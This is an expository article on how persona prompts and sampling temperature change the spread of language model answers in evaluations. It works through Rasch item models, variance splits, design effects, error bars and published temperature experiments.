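# Persona prompts and sampling temperature as ways to widen the range of answers in language model evaluation

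## Why evaluators change the role and the temperature

Evaluators test a language model by giving it a set of questions, called items, and scoring its answers. A model given a single prompt tends to produce a narrow range of answers, often the same one every time. Evaluators can widen that range with two easy changes. They can add a persona prompt, which assigns the model a role, such as "You are a teacher", or they can change the sampling temperature, a number that sets how strongly the model favours its most probable next token (a word or a piece of one). Neither change alters the model's parameters, the numbers set during training.

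A language model produces text one token at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far. A persona prompt is part of that text, so it changes the probabilities. Temperature is applied after they are computed. At temperature 0, the model always takes the most probable token. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) call this greedy decoding in *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of psychological testing applied to language models. Higher temperatures flatten the probabilities, so less likely tokens appear more often.

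As an illustration, suppose a multiple-choice item gives the price of a shirt after a 20% discount as 40 dollars and asks for the price before it. The options are 32, 48, 50 and 60. The right answer is 50, and 48 is the trap for anyone who simply adds 20% back on. An evaluator puts the item to one model as a student, a teacher and an engineer, at temperatures 0 and 1, five times in each setting (a setting being one combination of persona prompt, question wording and temperature). The answers might come out like this:

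| Role | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 48 five times | 48 three times, 50 twice |
| Teacher | 50 five times | 50 five times |
| Engineer | 50 five times | 50 four times, 48 once |

These thirty answers are a response pool, meaning all the answers an evaluator collects to a set of items, across every model, role, temperature and repeat. Twenty-one of them are right, but it is less clear how many test takers they represent. The table could show thirty observations of one test taker, six test takers (one for each setting), or three people, one of whom is bad at percentages. The conclusions depend heavily on which interpretation the evaluator chooses, even though the arithmetic is the same.

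Published experiments come close to this design. *Persona Non Grata* (Guerra-Solano and Li, 2026) gave five open models 41 personas, among them an engineer, a lawyer, a biologist and a chef. Four phrasings of the role, four of the question and three temperatures (0, 0.5 and 1) made 48 settings for each persona. With about 5,000 questions, each model produced nearly ten million answers. The personas did not include a student or teacher, but *EMNLP* (2025) gave models the role of a teacher and presented them with moral dilemmas at five temperatures from 0 to 1.

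### Respondents for item statistics

Evaluators change the role and the temperature for four main reasons: to get enough respondents for item statistics, to check that a score does not depend on one prompt, to find a correct answer among many attempts, and to imitate a varied human population.

Item statistics describe the questions in a test. Item difficulty is how hard a question is for a stated group of test takers, and item discrimination is how well it separates stronger test takers from weaker ones. *PATCH! Psychometrics-AssisTed benCHmarking of Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Fang and Oberski, 2024) uses an example with one easy item and two hard ones to explain why the percentage of correct answers is not enough. A model that solves the easy item and one hard item has the same accuracy as a model that solves both hard items, but the second result implies more proficiency. An item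 that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, cannot distinguish between the models.

An item's discrimination is often measured as the correlation, across test takers, between success on the item and the score on the rest of the test, which takes many test takers to estimate. Designers of human exams recruit hundreds or thousands of participants for pilot studies, according to Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*. Evaluators of language models typically have only 2 to 128 models to use as test takers, according to Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), who therefore used that range for their simulations in *Item Response Scaling Laws*.

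Evaluators can therefore count each model several times by giving it different prompts. In *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 793 English reading items to 42 models under four prompts, one neutral and three that asked for the answers of a low-, medium- or high-proficiency test taker. They treated each combination of model and prompt as a synthetic respondent, a set of model answers standing in for one test taker, which gave them 168 respondents. The 126 extra respondents added less than you would expect from their number, because the pool's limited ability to predict human item discrimination came mainly from differences between models.

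Takayama and Shimizu (2026) write in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that querying the same fixed model again may reduce noise in its answers but does not create additional independent respondents. They are referring to plain repetition. Giving the model a new role is a larger change, and whether it is large enough to create a new respondent has to be tested.

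Sometimes a model's answers show no variation to analyse. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), which queried GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 at temperature 0, reports three settings that gave no variance in most item responses. Its prompts drew on 100 personas, each a few short statements about a fictional person. De Duro, Franchino and Stella (2026), in *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics*, say with unusual frankness that they used personas "to maximise response variability". They had nine models fill in mental health questionnaires and explain each rating, under personas with randomly drawn ages, jobs, incomes and personality traits. They needed varied answers because they wanted to relate the language of the explanations to the scores. Maximising variety is reasonable for that purpose, but the resulting answers are a poor guide to how much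 the models differ when nothing is done to increase the variation.

### Ability and the Rasch model

Ability is the level of skill that a test's designers want to measure but can only infer from answers. Takayama and Shimizu treat ability as specific to one benchmark run in one way, and warn against reading it as general intelligence.

The simplest model that links ability to answers is the one that the Danish statistician Georg Rasch published in 1960. It gives each test taker one number for ability, θ, and each item one number for difficulty, b, on the same scale. The chance of a correct answer is the logistic function of the difference:

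P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

The chance of a correct answer is 50% when the test taker's ability equals the item's difficulty, about 73% when ability is 1 higher, and about 27% when it is 1 lower. Only the gap matters, so the scale has no natural zero and evaluators set one by convention, such as by making the average difficulty 0. A common extension multiplies the gap by the item's discrimination. When ability is 1 above difficulty, a discrimination of 2 raises the chance to 88%, while a discrimination of 0.5 lowers it to 62%, so the item distinguishes less well between test takers of different ability.

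To fit the model, an evaluator makes a table with a row for each respondent and a column for each item, then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best account for the right and wrong answers. The formula treats 42 models that each fill four rows the same way as 168 separate people. Takayama and Shimizu assume that respondents are independent when they calculate standard errors for item difficulty, and they note that related models can violate this assumption. Rows that are near copies of one another will usually make the difficulties look more precisely known than they are.

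*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) applies the Rasch model to coding agents, each of which consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions. The paper treats an agent's ability as the sum of a part for the language model and a part for the scaffold. One could treat a role the same way, as a fixed amount added to or subtracted from the language model's ability. That would work only if "You are a student" lowered the chances of success on items of every difficulty in the pattern the Rasch formula predicts, but the role could just as well lower them on percentage questions and leave them unchanged on grammar questions.

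### Robustness, search and imitation

An evaluator can check a score against other prompts without a theory of ability. An evaluator who reports 65% wants to know whether a slightly different instruction would have produced 60%, and treats such spread as a defect. Guerra-Solano and Li measured it as the average gap in accuracy between two settings, holding the persona fixed. The gap was 6.6 percentage points for the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and about 1 point for the one with 7 billion. The format of the question mattered more than the temperature.

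Someone who wants a working program or a correct proof may sample many answers in the hope that one is right. If a checker can recognise the right answer, failed attempts waste only computing time, and evaluators measure pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts at an item is correct. A model that solves an item once in a hundred tries will probably fail on a single attempt, but it has about a 63% chance of at least one success in a hundred independent attempts. Truong and colleagues studied repeated sampling with 12 models and up to 2,500 samples per question. The method requires a temperature above 0, because greedy decoding should give the same answer every time.

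The remaining purpose is to imitate people, largely because testing them takes money and time. Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Take Out Your Calculators* that a pilot study for school mathematics items can take up to thousands of dollars and weeks of work. They instead had a model play a classroom of students, with 25% below basic level, 35% basic, 25% proficient and 15% advanced, following the usual pattern in the US national assessment. They then fitted a Rasch model to the simulated answers to estimate how hard each of 631 items would be for real pupils.

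Raising the temperature can serve the same purpose. Säuberli and colleagues found that large models put almost all their probability on one answer option, while human test takers spread their answers over several, so they raised the temperature until the two distributions matched as closely as possible. They tuned it on the same human answers they then used for the comparison, so the match is a best case. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) reports a similar experiment with questionnaires, in which the fit to the human mean and spread kept improving up to the highest temperature tested. But a temperature chosen to reproduce the human spread will do so more or less by construction. People answer an item differently because they differ in knowledge or views, whereas a model at a higher temperature may only be drawing at random from its second and third choices.

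Roles can also distort the imitation by making answers depend too much on the description of the person. Researchers have used persona-prompted models as stand-ins for survey respondents since GPT-4 appeared in 2023, and *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) measured how far the description determines the answers. Relative to the variance in human answers, the variance explained by the persona was 0.617 for Gemini and 0.468 for GPT-5-mini, compared with 0.192 for humans. Two real engineers of the same age disagree about many things unrelated to engineering, and much of that disagreement is missing from the models' answers.

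### Reliability and validity

In psychological testing, reliability is the degree to which a measurement comes out the same when repeated. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of what it is supposed to measure. Synthetic respondents are often very reliable. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models as survey respondents, reports a test–retest figure of 0.93 for GPT-5.4, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But reliability is easy to achieve with a language model, because setting the temperature to 0 should make its answers nearly perfectly repeatable, whether or not they are valid.

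Song and Hong (2026), in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, show that synthetic answers can be internally consistent and still differ greatly from human ones. They took 14 questions about computer and smartphone skills that 6,245 Korean adults had answered, and gave them to a model under 1,300 personas that matched the population in age, education, region and sex. The synthetic answers had an internal consistency of about 0.94, which is excellent by the usual standards. (Internal consistency is a form of reliability that measures how well the items of a test agree with one another.) Yet the personas chose the lowest answer, "not at all", in 0.2–0.3% of cases, and the humans in 13.7–21.5%. Among people aged 60 and over with at most a primary education, 86.3% gave the lowest answer to every computer question, while none of the personas in that group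 did. A test developer working from the synthetic data would have merged the two lowest answer categories and asked for harder items only, and both decisions would have been wrong for the actual population.

The shirt item has the same problem on a smaller scale, because the wrong answers under the student role have three possible explanations. They might reflect a consistently lower level of skill, which would also appear on other percentage problems and when the same problem is repeated. With fixed parameters, this can only be ability in Takayama and Shimizu's narrow sense of performance under a particular way of running the test. The wording might also be responsible, in which case some other harmless change to the prompt would have moved the answer just as much. Evaluators can check for that with control paraphrases, which reword a neutral prompt without assigning a role. At least at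 temperature 1, the wrong answers may also be due to chance, which only repetition can reveal. *Calibrating the Instrument* (2026) faced this problem in a simulated population of 120 agents, where the spread between agents mixed real differences in their profiles with sampling noise. To isolate the noise, it sent one message 20 times to each of three fixed agents. For any response pool, evaluators therefore need evidence to determine how much of the spread comes from differences in ability, from wording and from chance.

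## What the spread of answers is made of

Chance enters a response pool every time the model picks a token. The model gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and a function called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The temperature, τ, divides every score before that step. Renze and Guven (2024) give the formula in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, where l_k is the logit of token k and the sum runs over all tokens j:

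P(k) = e^(l_k / τ) / Σ e^(l_j / τ)

Suppose that three answer options, each one token long, have logits of 2, 1 and 0. The formula gives these probabilities, rounded to the nearest percent:

| Option | Logit | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 87% | 67% | 51% |
| B | 1 | 12% | 24% | 31% |
| C | 0 | 2% | 9% | 19% |

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and a temperature close to 0 approximates greedy decoding, as *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) explains. With three options, the probability of each approaches one third at very high temperatures.

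Option A is the most likely answer in every column. Temperature divides all the logits by the same positive number, which flattens or sharpens the distribution without changing the order of the options. If a wrong option is the most likely, the right one stays below 50% at every temperature.

A persona prompt can change the logits themselves. If "You are a student" changed them to 1, 2 and 0, option B would rise from 24% to 67% at temperature 1, which no temperature could achieve with the original logits. A persona can also have the same effect as a change in temperature. If the prompt changed the logits to 4, 2 and 0, the probabilities at temperature 1 would be exactly those in the τ = 0.5 column, and an evaluator who saw only the answers to this item could not tell whether the persona or the temperature had changed.

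With only two options, the softmax has the same form as the Rasch model. The chance of a right answer is 1 / (1 + e^(−g/τ)), where τ is the temperature and g is the logit of the right option minus the logit of the wrong one. The gap g corresponds to ability minus difficulty in the Rasch formula, and 1/τ corresponds to discrimination in the extended version. When g is 1, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers the chance of a right answer from 73% to 62%. When g is −1, the same change raises it from 27% to 38%. A higher temperature therefore lowers accuracy on items that the model tends to get right and raises it on items that the model tends to get wrong, whereas a less able test taker does worse on both. For short answers like these, raising the temperature is a poor way to imitate weaker students, because it is closer to having the same student guess more often.

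### Answers longer than one token

The probability of a long answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it. Temperature rescales the token probabilities at each step separately. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sharpen Without Search* that this rescaling doesn't take into account the answers each token could lead to.

Suppose a model writes out its working for the shirt item from the previous section, where the right answer is 50. It starts with "Divide" 40% of the time and then always reaches 50. It starts with "Take" (as in "Take 20% of 40") 60% of the time. From there it reaches 48 in half of the cases, and 32 and 60 in a quarter each. If temperature acts on the opening word and on the choice that follows "Take", the final answers are distributed like this:

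| Final answer | τ = 0 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (right) | 0% | 31% | 40% | 45% |
| 48 | 100% | 46% | 30% | 23% |
| 32 | 0% | 12% | 15% | 16% |
| 60 | 0% | 12% | 15% | 16% |

At temperature 1, the right answer is more likely than any other single answer, but the model is still wrong 60% of the time. At 0.5, the most likely answer is 48. Greedy decoding always starts with "Take", so it never gets the item right. Here, changing the temperature changes the ranking of the complete answers but not the ranking of the options at either step. If 48 had been the right answer, raising the temperature would have lowered accuracy instead of raising it.

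Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* that lowering the temperature is different from sharpening the distribution of whole answers. Sharpening raises the probability of each whole answer to a power and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the example, a power of 2 would raise the probability of the right answer from 40% to 54%, whereas the corresponding temperature, 0.5, would lower it to 31%. They connect this difference to "pivotal tokens", a few choices that largely determine whether an answer will be correct.

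Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model solved 66.8% of 250 problems when it generated one answer to each, and 79.2% with a procedure that built up sixteen candidate answers and approximately sharpened the distribution of whole answers. It is unclear how much of that gain comes from sharpening itself, because *A Critical Look at Power Sampling* finds that such procedures fail to sample the sharpened distribution accurately on realistic computing budgets.

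Pivotal tokens also make the effect of a role prompt harder to interpret. If "You are a teacher" made the model start with "Divide" 80% of the time, its accuracy on the item would double, even though its arithmetic after the first word would be no better than before.

### Chance within a role and differences between roles

Evaluators can separate chance from differences between roles with the law of total variance. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.) For a score Y and a role R,

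Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | R)] + Var(E[Y | R])

The term E[Var(Y | R)] is the variance among repeated answers under the same role, averaged over the roles. The term Var(E[Y | R]) is the variance of the roles' average scores.

A model might answer an item correctly with probability 0.5 as a student, 0.7 as a teacher and 0.9 as an engineer. Each answer scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong, so its score has a variance of p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a right answer. If each role supplies a third of the answers, the overall mean score is 0.7.

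| Role | Chance of a right answer | Variance within the role | Squared distance from 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Teacher | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Engineer | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.183 | 0.027 |

The total variance is 0.21, of which 0.183 comes from chance within a role and 0.027 from differences between roles. The roles account for only 13% of the variance, even though the engineer is almost twice as likely as the student to be right.

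The total variance doesn't show how much of the spread is due to luck. Whenever 70% of the answers are right, the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. This could happen because every role has a 70% chance of being right, in which case all of the variance is due to luck, or because seven roles out of ten are always right and three are always wrong, in which case none of it is.

The same applies to differences between items. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) analysed 22 models for NIST, the US standards agency. Some models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. They were more consistent across repeats of the same item on the table problems than on the logic problems, but their accuracy also varied more from one item to the next.

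An evaluator therefore needs repeated answers under each role, and a handful may not be enough. With K answers per role, random variation among the answers adds an average of 0.183/K to the variance of the observed role averages. With five answers per role, it adds 0.037, which is more than the real variance between roles.

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) collected enough repeats for such a split in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*. They asked 12 models for uses for a plastic bottle, with ten prompts, one of which assigned a creative persona, and ran each combination of model and prompt 100 times. They counted the ideas in each answer and used an automatic scorer to rate their originality.

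| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Repeats of the same prompt on the same model | 11% | 34% |

Most of the remaining variance comes from prompts that work differently on different models. With the same models, the same prompts account for over a third of the variance in one score and almost none in the other, so a general figure for how much prompts matter would mean little. The share of variance from repeated runs also depends on temperature, which Haase and colleagues left at each provider's default.

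*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) extends the split to items, prompt wordings, models, repeats and the interactions between them. The interaction between prompt and item matters most for claims about ability, because it shows whether a role affects all items alike. Measuring it requires more than one item.

Messing treats prompt wordings as a random sample from all the equivalent wordings an evaluator might have used. He treats temperature as a fixed "dose", because evaluators choose it deliberately and rarely want to generalise to other temperatures. Persona prompts fit the first treatment badly, because Messing requires all wordings to keep the task the same, and "You are a student" may change the task from answering correctly to answering as a student would. Unless an evaluator can rule that out, it seems safer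 to treat personas as fixed, like temperature, and to report results for each one.

### Why ninety answer sets can be worth two

Ninety sets of answers from one model do not count as ninety test takers if the aim is to learn about models in general, because the same training process produced them all. Milička (2024) argues in *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* that neither repeats of a prompt, even at a high temperature, nor different personas on one model are independent trials.

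Whether repeats count as independent depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Separate runs of one model at one setting are independent in the way that throws of one loaded die are. You can learn a lot from ninety throws about how that die is loaded, but very little about other dice from the same factory. Statisticians call treating the ninety throws as ninety dice pseudoreplication. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) compares it to an experiment in which one participant reads 40 sentences, which yields 40 observations but still only one participant.

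Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, which Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) apply to language models in *GYROval*, a test of cultural values. For n answer sets per model,

design effect = 1 + (n − 1) × ICC

where ICC is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that lies between models. It is also the correlation between two answer sets from the same model. Dividing the number of answer sets by the design effect gives the number of independent sets that would carry the same information about the average across models.

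With 90 answer sets from one model and an ICC of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 89 × 0.5 = 45.5, so the 90 sets carry as much information as about two independent ones (90 / 45.5). An evaluator who ignored this would report a standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the value it is meant to estimate) almost seven times too small. More repeats would hardly help, since 900 sets are also equivalent to about two. The result is two rather than one because a single answer set reflects luck as well as the model's own tendencies. Averaging over 90 sets removes nearly all of the luck, which reduces the error about as much as adding one answer set from a second model would.

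An ICC of 0.5 is realistic for some scores, since Haase and colleagues traced 51% of the variance in the number of ideas to the model. At this ICC, if the same 90 answer sets came from ten models, nine from each, the design effect would be 5 and the sets would be equivalent to 18 independent ones. The 168 synthetic respondents that Chen and colleagues made from 42 models would be equivalent to about 67 independent respondents. These figures apply to an average score, and a statistic such as item discrimination needs its own correction.

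Raising the temperature can raise the cap on the effective number without telling the evaluator anything more about other models. The added chance variation may lower the ICC to, say, 0.2, which raises the cap from two to five, but each of the five answer sets is noisier than before. If the differences between models stay the same, so does the uncertainty that remains after unlimited repeats. An evaluator can't estimate the ICC from a single model's answers, because estimating the variance between models takes several models.

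A company that wants to know how often one model, with one prompt at temperature 0.7, answers a particular item correctly can still run that item 90 times and count 90 observations. Milička likewise considers it safe to generalise to the same model with the same parameters and a similar way of choosing prompts. But under Lin's rule, the independent unit for claims about roles in general on one model is the prompt condition, so three roles with 30 repeats each provide three units.

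A study needs to test many models to support claims about language models in general. Lin advises treating results from fewer than five models as a description of those models only. Didenko and colleagues note that with 11 to 20 models, tests designed to have a 5% false positive rate actually have a rate of 8% to 12%. Milička points out that separate models are not fully independent, because developers train them on similar texts and sometimes on the output of older models.

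### Error bars from item averages

Items are a sample too. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, assumes that an evaluator has drawn the items at random from a very large population of possible items, and wants to know how well the model would do on all of them. He splits the score on item i into the model's average score on that item, x_i, and a random part with variance σ_i². For n independent items with K answers to each, the squared standard error of the overall score is

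SE² = (Var(x) + E[σ²] / K) / n

Var(x) is the variance of the average scores across items, and E[σ²] is the variance among repeated answers to the same item, averaged over all items. Repeating each item K times divides only E[σ²] by K, while adding items reduces what both terms contribute to the variance of the overall average score.

To compute the standard error from data, an evaluator averages the K scores on each item, takes the standard deviation of the n averages and divides it by the square root of n. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors from the overall mean gives a 95% confidence interval. Miller rejects treating all K × n answers as separate observations because answers to the same item are not independent draws from the population of items.

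Miller works through a case in which the model's chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the items. Var(x) is then 1/12 and E[σ²] is 1/6. For a test of 100 items, the two methods give these standard errors, in percentage points:

| Answers per item | From item averages | From all answers pooled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 2.9 | 0.5 |

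With 10 answers per item, pooling makes the error look half its correct size, and with 100 answers, just over a sixth. The correct error never falls below 2.9 points, however often the evaluator repeats the test. Resampling can remove at most two thirds of the total variance, and two answers per item already remove one third.

Related questions create the same problem as related answers. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. When Miller accounted for this grouping in results from Anthropic models, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34.

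The limit on resampling applies to what Keller and colleagues call generalized accuracy, or performance on the wider population of similar items. They contrast it with benchmark accuracy, or performance on only the items in the test. For benchmark accuracy, differences between items are not a source of error, so repeats can reduce the uncertainty as far as the budget allows.

How much resampling helps also depends on the comparison. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) measured the variation due to item difficulty and the variation due to chance for many pairs of models. When two models answer the same items, much of the variation in difficulty cancels out, and chance was typically the larger part of what remained, so averaging repeated answers is worthwhile in that case.

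When estimating a single model's score, it is often better to spend the budget on something other than repeating each question. Messing simulated budgets for MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and found that asking every question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan that first added questions and then varied the prompt wording. In another analysis, cited by Didenko and colleagues, increasing the repeats from 1 to 20 raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

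When the answer is a single token, an evaluator can avoid sampling. Miller recommends recording the probability that the model gives to the right option instead. If option A in the opening example were right, the model would score 0.67 at temperature 1, with no random variation from sampling. This method requires access to the probabilities and does not work for answers that depend on written reasoning.

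### Why a lower temperature is not a cure for noise

An evaluator could also remove the random part by setting the temperature to 0. Miller advises against this unless the aim is to study the model at the new temperature.

Suppose the 100 items in the table above are true/false items with one-token answers. At temperature 0, the model always gets an item right if its chance of doing so at temperature 1 was above 50%, and always gets it wrong if its chance was below 50%. The variance of repeated answers falls from 1/6 to 0, but the variance between items rises from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total for a single run is still 1/4. Repeating the run at temperature 1 could reduce the standard error from 5 points to 2.9, but at temperature 0 it stays at 5 however many times the evaluator repeats the run.

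The score stayed at 50% in that case because the case is symmetric. In Miller's other case, the chances of success at temperature 1 are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, with an average of 2/3. Three quarters of the items lie above 50%, so the score at temperature 0 is 3/4. Each score is correct for its own temperature, but using the temperature 0 score to estimate performance at temperature 1 would give a result about 8 points too high. Averaging repeated answers does not change the expected score.

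Wang found the same exchange on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Chance accounted for most of the error at temperature 0.8 and differences between items for most of it at 0.2, while the total error was similar. Renze and Guven found that results on individual problems were all-or-nothing at temperature 0 and more random from 0.1 upwards, but average accuracy over all the problems was similar.

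Temperature also changes how different the roles appear to be. Suppose the item that the student, teacher and engineer answer with chances of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 is a true/false item with a one-token answer. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 changes the chances to 0.50, 0.84 and 0.99. The average rises from 70% to 78%, and the roles' share of the variance rises from 13% to 24%, although the prompts and the model's logits have not changed. Temperature 0 distorts the comparison further, making two roles with chances of 49% and 51% always disagree and two roles with chances of 51% and 99% always agree.

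## Experiments that change the temperature

Prompting guides long recommended low temperatures for factual work and high temperatures for creative work, with little evidence beyond anecdote. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 described the temperatures in its own tests as a best guess. Renze and Guven collected these examples and ran a systematic experiment in 2024, on models that are now several generations old.

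The multiple-choice questions came from ten problem sets covering mathematics, science, medicine, law school entrance tests and common sense. GPT-3.5 answered a set of 1,000 questions, and all nine models tested, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 2, answered a smaller set of 100. The models reasoned step by step before choosing an option, and they answered every question ten times at each of eleven temperatures from 0 to 1. GPT-3.5 also answered the smaller set with five different prompts, including one that described it as an expert in the subject.

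### A stable average from 0 to 1

GPT-3.5's mean accuracy on the 1,000 questions did not change significantly with temperature. Renze and Guven used the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks the scores from all temperatures together and checks whether the ranks tend to be higher at some temperatures than at others. The test statistic, H, averages 10 when eleven groups do not differ. The result was H(10) = 10.439 (p = 0.403), so if temperature had no effect, a value at least this large would occur about 40% of the time. None of the nine models showed a significant change on the smaller exam either.

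At temperatures above 1, however, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell quickly and reached zero at about 1.6. Renze and Guven tested no other model in that range. Random guessing would have scored roughly 20 to 25%, so a score of zero means the model had stopped producing recognizable answers.

A p-value of 0.403 does not show that temperature has no effect, and the results from the smaller exam are weaker evidence than they look. The p-values for seven of the nine models and all five prompts are above 0.95, but only about one in twenty would be that high if the groups were independent and temperature had no effect. They are so high because the same 100 questions appear at every temperature, which makes the groups much more alike than independent samples would be. The Kruskal–Wallis test ignores this pairing and treats the large differences in difficulty between questions as noise, which can hide a small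 but consistent effect of temperature. A paired test, which compares each question with itself at another temperature, would have been more sensitive.

Although GPT-3.5's average accuracy was stable, its accuracy on some individual questions changed significantly with temperature. When each of the ten problem sets was tested separately, two gave significant results: analytical reasoning questions from the law school admission test (p < 0.001) and SAT mathematics (p = 0.019). In follow-up comparisons, both results came from the difference between temperature 0, where repeated answers to a question were all right or all wrong, and higher temperatures, where answers were more random. The gains and losses on individual questions roughly cancelled, as with the two-option items in the previous section.

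An evaluator who pools answers from several temperatures can therefore change the item statistics without changing the score. The wording of the answers also became more varied as the temperature rose, on every text similarity measure Renze and Guven used, while accuracy held steady. At least for these models, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 does not turn a strong test taker into a weak one.

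### Larger swings on mathematics problems

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* that temperature could change a model's score by up to 15%. They tested nine open models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, all trained to write long chains of reasoning, on 30 competition problems from AIME 2024, 40 from AMC 2023, and the 500 mathematics problems in MATH500. They used the same eleven temperatures from 0 to 1, and the higher ones tended to give better accuracy. Renze and Guven had recommended temperature 0 for problem solving, but Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend finding the best temperature for each model and comparing models at those temperatures.

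Some of the disagreement comes from how the two papers summarise their results. One paper's "up to 15%" is the largest change among 27 combinations of model and test. The other's single p-value for 1,000 questions describes an average over ten problem sets, including two where results did change with temperature.

Small tests also make scores noisier. One problem on AIME is worth 3.3 percentage points, and scores varied by 5 to 15 points between runs that differed only in the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random draws. Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged ten runs at each temperature on the two small tests. If the standard deviation between runs is 5 points, an average of ten runs has a standard error of 1.6 points, and the highest and lowest of eleven such averages would differ by about 5 points even if temperature had no effect. Chance could easily explain a good part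 of the largest differences between temperatures, but it is a poor explanation for their direction, because higher temperatures gave better peak accuracy on all three tests, including the one with 500 problems.

A small set of questions does not by itself make accuracy vary widely with temperature. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, gave the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 to Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, and sampled 1,024 answers to each problem at each temperature from 0.1 to 1.2. With that many samples, chance has little effect on the averages, and average accuracy was nearly the same at every temperature.

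The experiments also differ in answer length. The models that Hochlehnert and colleagues tested could write up to 32,768 tokens per answer, and temperature can change the outcome at each step. In the shirt example, greedy decoding always opened with the wrong word and never recovered. A long solution gives the model many more chances to make such mistakes, and some randomness gives it a chance of avoiding them.

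High temperatures should also be riskier for longer answers. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a slip that ruins the answer, a 300-token answer avoids such slips 97% of the time, but a 10,000-token answer does so only 37% of the time. Hochlehnert and colleagues limited this risk with a filter called top-p, set to 0.9, so that at each step the model samples only from the most probable tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. Their finding that higher temperatures help applies to temperature combined with this filter, and it may not hold without it.

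The clearest evidence that the type of model matters comes from Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*. They gave several models programming problems from one test, LiveCodeBench, and typically sampled about 1,500 programs for each problem at each temperature. Unit tests, which run a program and compare its output with the expected one, decided whether each program was correct. These are the chances of success on a single attempt, averaged over problems:

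| Model | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 34.4% | 38.9% | 40.2% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.8% | 18.1% | 14.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 58.0% | 57.3% |

Each row leaves out the problems that its model almost never solved, so the rows are not comparable, but within a row the problems are the same at every temperature. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1 increased GPT-OSS's accuracy by nearly 6 points, lowered Mistral's by 3.5 and changed Qwen3-8B's by about 1. An evaluator who generalized from any one of these models would have been wrong about at least one of the others.

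The temperature at which accuracy collapses also varies. At temperature 2, GPT-OSS solved 0.7% of the programming problems on a single attempt and Mistral almost none, which fits the earlier collapse of GPT-3.5. But Qwen3-8B did best at temperatures of 2.5 to 3 on difficult questions from Hi-ToM, a test of reasoning about what people believe about other people's beliefs. The Hi-ToM prompts list 15 options, so a random choice is right one time in fifteen, and naming an option takes much less coherence than writing a working program.

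### A paired comparison of temperatures 0 and 1

*Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, August 2026) compares temperatures while avoiding two weaknesses of the earlier experiments, their small tests and unpaired statistics. Its benchmark has 1,094 questions about obscure facts on which published sources disagree. For example, sources give Mother Teresa's date of birth as either August 26 or August 27, 1910. A model achieves complete recall on a question if it gives every documented answer and nothing false. Four open models answered all the questions at temperature 0 and again at temperature 1, with every other setting unchanged.

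Complete recall differed by at most 0.46 percentage points between temperature 1 and temperature 0. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 22.67% at temperature 1 and 22.49% at temperature 0. Pan and colleagues found no significant change for any of the four models (p ≥ 0.53 for each) using McNemar's test, which considers only the questions on which the two conditions gave different results. The ranking of the models also stayed the same.

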